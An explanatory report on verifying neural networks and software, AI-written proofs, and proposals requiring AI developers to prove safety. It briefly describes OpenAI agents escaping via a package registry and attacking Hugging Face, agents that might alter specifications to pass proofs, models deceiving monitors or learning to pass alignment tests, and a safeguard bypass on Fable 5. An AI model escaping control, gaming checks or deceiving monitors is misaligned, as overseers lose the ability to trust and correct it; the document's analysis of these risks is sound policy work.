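These are averages over 151 networks that the researchers trained for the same task. The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation is incomplete, and a valid proof must allow for the worst possible effect of everything left out. The omitted parts were small and did little harm in practice, but nobody could show that in a short proof. Treating them more crudely lowered the 70% in the last row to 35%. Gross and colleagues warn that the effects of such omissions can build up from one component to the next, which would make the guarantees worthless for larger networks.

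The first method is impractical for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten pieces. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a checker that can only run the model may have to try all of them, unless the texts have structure it can exploit.

Researchers have since proved properties of parts of larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guaranteed limits on how attention behaves in the first two layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The limits hold for inputs close to a handful of sample texts and do not cover the whole model's output.

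### The present limit of scale

Since 2020, verification researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track tasks, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. A deliberately simple tool solved 1,551, so nearly half the tasks are no longer hard.

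The largest network had 138 million parameters. Its 18 tasks were to determine whether an image classifier would change its answer if someone slightly altered anywhere from one pixel to the whole image. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, but Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 397 billion parameters, about 2,900 times as many.

| Network | Parameters | What researchers tried to prove |
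|---|---|---|
| Largest-of-four transformer | 8,320 | A minimum accuracy over all inputs |
| One ACAS Xu network | 13,000 | Properties of single pieces of advice |
| Vision transformers in the competition's dedicated test | 68,000–76,000 | The same label after tiny changes to chosen images |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | Limits on attention in two layers, near a few texts |
| Largest network in the competition | 138 million | The same label after small changes to chosen images |

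The difference in size understates the gap, because these properties are also narrow. The competition's test closest to a chatbot involves recognising certain sentences, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a machine. One model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a second network classifies the list. The tools verify only the second network, which has about 4,000 parameters.

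Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a network trained to withstand changes of 2 brightness steps out of 255 classified 84% of ordinary images correctly, while a network with the same architecture trained to withstand 8 steps classified only 57% correctly. A company in a race would be reluctant to accept such a loss of accuracy.

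The verifiers are also software and can make mistakes. The tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers hope to eventually require every tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 tasks with no recorded errors. Two people at Stony Brook University created it in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code.

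### AI that writes proofs

AI systems now also write long computer-checked proofs, including proofs of famous open problems such as the Millennium Prize problem that OpenAI's model settled in September 2026. They have also formalised older mathematics, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. Anthropic's formal version takes 13 million lines of Lean, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). That is 65 times the length of the seL4 proof.

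For software, the most detailed evidence on success and cost comes from *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 849 functions from eight verified systems, including an operating system and a memory allocator, removed the human proofs and asked AI models to write new ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, performed best. In the easier version of the task, it could use the lemmas, or intermediate results, that the human experts had stated, but not the experts' proofs of them.

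| Task for Claude Opus 4.5 | Success rate | Cost per task | Cost per finished proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 849 functions, with lemmas | 94% | $14 | $15 |
| 460 functions, without lemmas | 87% | $52 | $60 |
| Hardest project, without lemmas | 41% | $96 | $234 |

Memory of published proofs does not explain these results. The model proved 93% of the functions from an operating system whose code was not public when its training ended. AI models also completed 33 proofs that human experts on an operating-system project had not yet finished. OpenAI's o4-mini, a smaller model from seven months earlier, proved only 17% of the functions using a similar general-purpose coding agent.

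Other tests show the same rapid improvement. In DafnyBench, a model fills in the missing hints that a verifier needs to check 782 short programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports an original best score of 68%, by Claude 3 Opus. *AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7% for a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. AI has also proved parts of seL4. According to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), a specialised prover succeeded on 341 of 660 theorems from the seL4 proof, or 52%. The best earlier result was 27%, on a different sample.

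Large proofs are still difficult for AI when it has to find the overall structure. *SeVerus* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models and found that they succeeded less often and cost more to run as researchers removed more of the surrounding proof. On three small projects, however, two of the models rebuilt the entire proof. The cheaper of the two matched the other's overall score at a fifth of the cost.

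In nearly all these tests, the AI only had to find the proof. People had already written the specification and the program, and had designed the program to be verifiable.

### When the proof is right and the system fails

In the seL4 project, the abstract specification took four person-months to write, and the proof specific to the kernel took 11 person-years. If AI did 99% of that proof work, people would have about six person-weeks of it left to do, less than half the time they spent on the specification.

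Because finding a proof by hand is difficult, it also forces people to look closely at what they are asking for, a benefit that automation could remove. While Klein and colleagues were proving that the design matched the abstract specification, they made some 300 changes to the specification and 200 to the design. About half of these changes dealt with bugs. An AI agent might instead change the specification just to make the proof succeed, so Yang and colleagues used a separate program to make sure that their agents did not alter the task.

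A specification can also be too weak from the start. If it requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examines this problem in AI-written code, where a program can pass the verifier because its specification is missing or trivially true.

Even a sensible specification can leave out something essential. The AxDafny system wrote verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competitive programming problems. When the researchers translated these 52 programs into Python and ran the competition's ordinary tests, only six passed. Another 44 were too slow and two used too much memory, which the specifications had not ruled out. Python is a slow language, so the translation may have caused some of the failures.

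In another project, ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a program that compresses files. One of their main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. On its own, this would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged, so the agents needed other theorems too. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts how its author set a Claude agent to attack the program, without telling it that the code was verified. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere:

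- The part that reads archive files had no proofs. A 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes of data could crash it.
- The Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs, could reserve far too little memory and then write past the end of it. Every version of Lean had this fault.

This is strong evidence that verification worked where the agents applied it. The second fault also affected programs unrelated to lean-zip, which shows how much can depend on a few shared components.

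Trail of Bits, a security company, found another fault in Lean while using GPT-5.6 to review code. If a program asked for a single character at an extremely distant position in a text, Lean's logical definition returned nothing, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Anyone could use this contradiction to "prove" any statement, and the company used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The fault was outside Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, and a careful reader could spot the trick because Lean listed an extra assumption. The Lean team fixed the fault within five days. Few people will read more of a 13-million-line proof than the theorem and the list of assumptions, so that list has to be complete.

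The mathematical model can also differ from the computer. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can learn much about any one person in the data. Its standard proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round them. Slides by Lean (2026) describe how an attack exploited this rounding to break the privacy guarantee. Researchers responded with SampCert, which has more than 12,000 lines of proof that its code generates the noise correctly. Amazon uses it in a commercial service, and for one common kind of noise it is more than twice as fast as an unverified alternative.

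Engineers could fix each of these problems once they knew about it, by specifying a time limit, verifying the archive reader or modelling the rounding. A frontier model is a harder problem because nobody can yet list everything it must not do, or model how the world would respond. For now, proofs that take less work to produce are more useful for the software around the model, such as the package registry through which OpenAI's agents escaped.

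## Requiring developers to show that a system is safe

A developer that spends months verifying its software can lose to a rival that skips this step. A law could remove the rival's advantage by forbidding anyone to build or release a potentially dangerous AI system without evidence that it is safe. In the first two-firm table, a firm that goes fast while its rival is careful gets 4 instead of 3, but it would get nothing if a regulator blocked the rushed system.

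If the regulator blocks a rushed system with probability *d* and always lets a careful one through, going fast against a careful rival is worth 4(1 − *d*), which is less than the 3 from being careful once *d* is above 25%. Going fast against a fast rival is worth 2(1 − *d*), which is less than the 1 from being careful once *d* is above 50%. The second threshold would be lower if we counted what a firm gains when the regulator blocks its rival. So the regulator can miss many rushed systems and still end the race, but it has to tell them from careful ones.

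### Russell's red lines

In his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) for a US Senate forum, Russell proposed that developers should have to show regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as makers of medicines, aircraft and nuclear power plants do. He would begin with obviously unacceptable acts, which he calls "red lines". His list included self-replication, breaking into other computer systems, revealing classified information and defaming real people. In his 2024 talk, he added advising terrorists on how to build biological weapons.

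The developer would have to prove in advance that its system will not cross these red lines. As a backup, it might have to build in an off switch and a violation detector that nobody can remove. Any system that crossed a line would have to come off the market at once. This would apply to every copy of an open-source system, so each copy would have to register itself and contain code that lets regulators shut it down. Russell calls the red lines "necessary but not sufficient", because a system could respect all of them and still do harm.

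The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face crossed the line against breaking into computers. But Russell's 2023 rule applies when a model is released, and OpenAI was still testing the model internally. To prevent such an accident, the rule would have to apply before testing begins.

Companies object that they cannot make high-confidence statements about their systems, so strict rules would give China the lead. Russell replies with a story in which the aviation industry breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because in tests they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. He argues that the rest of humanity need not lower its standards to suit the companies' choice of technology. That seems fair, but aviation had a better technology available. Until somebody builds a provably safe AI of similar ability, Russell's rule would amount to a ban.

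### One in 100 million

Russell also bases a limit on the acceptable risk of extinction on the safety standard for nuclear power. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he takes the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown to be one in 10 million a year. He puts the acceptable chance of extinction at between one in 100 million and one in a billion, and concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

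That factor implies that AI carries a risk of about one in 1,000 a year. The interview also cites much higher estimates from company leaders, such as 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai and 25% from Amodei, but without a stated time period. Russell's starting point also varies. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports that he used one in a million a year for a meltdown. The figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

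If anything, his limit is lenient. Suppose a meltdown killed 10,000 people. Extinction would kill about 8 billion, or 800,000 times as many, so a limit set in strict proportion to deaths would be one in 8 trillion a year. But people accept risks in return for benefits, and AI could bring larger benefits than nuclear power.

No present method can show that the risk is as small as one in 100 million. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 300 million years without a catastrophe, by the statistical rule used for the simulated hospital patients, and the same systems would have to be in use throughout. A proof is only as reliable as its assumptions, so it doesn't solve this problem. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the world model omits something important, the proof cannot show that the risk is below one in 1,000.

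Nuclear engineers estimate very low accident probabilities by combining failure rates they can measure. If two cooling pumps each fail once in 1,000 uses, and no single fault can disable both, they will fail together once in a million uses. Nobody has a comparable list of failure rates for the parts of a language model, and its safeguards may not fail independently. A model that learns to deceive one monitor may also be able to deceive a second built the same way.

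### Three other designs

Other proposals ask for different evidence or apply at a different point in development.

| Proposal | What requires evidence | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Russell, 2023 | Releasing a system | Proof that it will not cross the red lines |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, plus strong public support |
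| Amodei, June 2026 | Releasing a model trained with more than a set amount of computation | Independent tests for four kinds of risk |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Continuing to operate as a frontier AI company | Independent forecasts that the company's risk is below a limit |

Russell signed the superintelligence statement published by the Future of Life Institute. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he stresses that such a call would only require AGI to wait until its makers can convince scientists that it is safe and the public broadly accepts it. Because the statement covers development, it addresses dangers that arise before release. But it does not specify who decides when scientists agree, and companies could keep racing towards whatever counts as superintelligence.

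In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. A government agency or government-authorised private organisations would test AI models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable.

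Amodei's proposal differs from Russell's rule when nobody can tell how dangerous a model is. If the tests find nothing alarming but the testers don't trust them, the company could probably go ahead under Amodei's wording, because the government would have to find unacceptable risk before blocking the model. Under Russell's rule, the company could not go ahead, because it would not have shown that the model was safe.

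The AI Futures Project would have the government regulate the risk from everything a company does, including training and internal use. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a regime in which several outside assessors have the same access as employees. Each assessor forecasts the company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government compares a weighted average of the forecasts with a legal limit. A company near the limit could slow down, withdraw a suspicious model or switch to safer algorithms, even ones that need ten times as much computing power.

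Like Gan's model, their illustration starts with an 18-month takeoff at full speed and a 75% risk, in this case of an AI takeover. The regime might reduce that risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. They calculate that with three companies, the average limit would be roughly 1% a month each. At exactly 1%, the combined risk reaches 40% after about 17 months. If the regime extended the period to 30 months, the limit would have to be just under 0.6% to reach the same combined risk.

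Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that a 1% risk each month is "enormously high". The FAA allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1% a month is nearly 14,000 times that rate. It also adds up to about 11% a year, which is 11 million times Russell's looser limit. Russell asks how much risk people should accept. The AI Futures Project instead asks how low the United States could keep the risk on its own without falling behind China, and nobody has shown that the public would accept that level.

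### How a safety case differs from a proof

The assessors would base their forecasts on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. They start the safety case when they begin to develop a system and update it until they retire the system.

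For the invented hospital pump, the proof shows that the amount of drug in the patient's body never exceeds 10 mg if the body removes at least 10% of it an hour. A safety case could include that proof, together with clinical data on how fast patients remove the drug, inspection records for the motor and a procedure for recording earlier injections. A computer can check the proof, but people have to judge whether the rest is good enough.

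A safety case concerns one system, while policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set rules for a whole company. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that writing out the case for a system's safety can help developers and outsiders find weak points in the reasoning.

### What developers can show today

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to a safety case. Its argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings has eight main claims. Two of them are that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely", and that, if it did exist, Anthropic's precautions would be "somewhat likely" to prevent it from causing a catastrophe.

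If those phrases mean 2% and 60%, the remaining risk would be 2% × 40% = 0.8%, which is 800,000 times one in 100 million. To reach a much lower figure, Anthropic has to argue that its models could not cause a catastrophe even if they tried.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the evaluator METR agree with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They give less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubt that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

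This October review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions in response to the company's comments.

METR had much more access for its next review, on AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered Anthropic's previous report from February, had concluded that the evidence did not adequately support a rating of "very low".

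The argument that a model is safe because it can't cause a catastrophe gets weaker with each new model. If a model could cause one, its developer would need evidence about what the model is inclined to do, which is much harder to get. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on the tests.

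OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would cover internal models like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

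In the two-firm example, a regulator could stop both firms before they reached a dangerous level of capability. Above that level, it would struggle to tell the careful firm from the rushed one.

### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. Amodei, whose company supported all three, describes them as transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. Developers do not have to persuade a regulator that a model is safe before they release it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's decisions about how to apply its law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

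Federal review is voluntary, and the office that performs it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a $15 million budget, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*. The government has still blocked models. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials. No systematic evaluation had found Fable 5 riskier than other models. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says the government was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. Such decisions give companies little reason to be careful, because they cannot know what evidence would satisfy the government.

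OpenAI has proposed making CAISI's evaluation compulsory before release. However, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a model under this plan, and that a company could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The rule would therefore matter only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to meet the deadline.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Developers that follow its code of practice also send the regulator a report explaining why they consider a new model's risks acceptable. This report resembles a safety case, but developers do not need the regulator's approval. The duty to report incidents is also uncertain. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that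 the Act defines an incident in terms of AI systems, not the models inside them, so a literal reading could defeat the duty's purpose.

China has required security assessments of many public generative AI services since 2023. The assessments deal mainly with prohibited content and do not require developers to show that people would keep control of a powerful model.

### Safety on paper

A requirement to show that a system is safe can fail even if every company complies with it. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects companies to keep taking the same risks with official approval. They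 might also avoid tests that could produce a reason to stop them.

Anthropic's safeguards show that practice can differ from what is documented. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on some of the company's traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. A safety case that relied on those filters would have been wrong for eleven months, even if they had performed well in tests. Anthropic did disclose the failure, but late, in its August report.

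A long list of requirements would not necessarily help. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly found that rigid rules in its own safety policy took up most of its compliance work but mattered little, while the rules did not cover some of the biggest risks. Evaluators inside the company can check what is running, but they still need a way to interpret what they find.

Russell argues that a legal requirement would make companies fund research into the missing methods for showing that a system is safe. Lifland and colleagues would start with rules that are easier to enforce. For example, each company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power for serving customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. Auditors could check this without deciding whether a model is safe. Westover suggests temporarily banning companies from using models less than six months old for AI research.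 Such rules would delay harmless and useful work, but they would allow time to develop better ways of assessing risk.

Companies also have an interest in a common standard. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan that would require all developers to show adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI argues that shared rules would reduce the disadvantage a company faces when it holds back alone. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify where the threshold is or how a developer would pass the check.

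### Large firms and political favourites

Preparing a safety case costs much the same for a large company as for a small one. A $50 million case would have cost OpenAI less than 1% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but could stop a start-up altogether. Anthropic (2026) tries to avoid this by proposing revenue and spending thresholds that cover only very large developers. This protects most small firms but does less for a new company trying to reach the frontier. Such a company would already need enormous sums for chips, however.

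Favouritism may be a bigger danger. A limit on computing power applies equally to everyone, and outsiders can see any exception a government makes. A safety case depends on judgement, so an official could approve a friendly company and reject its rival on similar evidence. The order against Fable 5 shows that a complaint from one company can lead the government to block another's product. Amodei wants legal protection against arbitrary decisions. The AI Futures Project's use of several assessors, weighted identically for every company, would make bias harder, but the government could still influence the result if it chose all the assessors.

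### If one country abstains

Lifland and colleagues argue that the United States has enough of a lead to adopt such a rule first, even though companies in countries without one could keep the advantage of going fast. They put the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods. If China came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again. Meanwhile, better security might reduce theft and even lengthen the lead.

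In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, this extra computing power gives the United States more research labour and faster progress, so a delay of a few months matters less. The argument depends on export controls continuing to work, and on American companies being able to use their chips effectively even if China pools its own.

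Neither reply shows that one country could make the risk very small. In the AI Futures Project's illustration of what the United States might achieve alone, the risk is still about 40%. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making it very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead, and so would probably require international coordination. Anything close to Russell's limit would probably need China's cooperation. Russell thinks agreement is possible because every state wants to keep control of its AI, and he cites the treaties on ozone-destroying chemicals and nuclear safety. The states would still have to verify each other's compliance.
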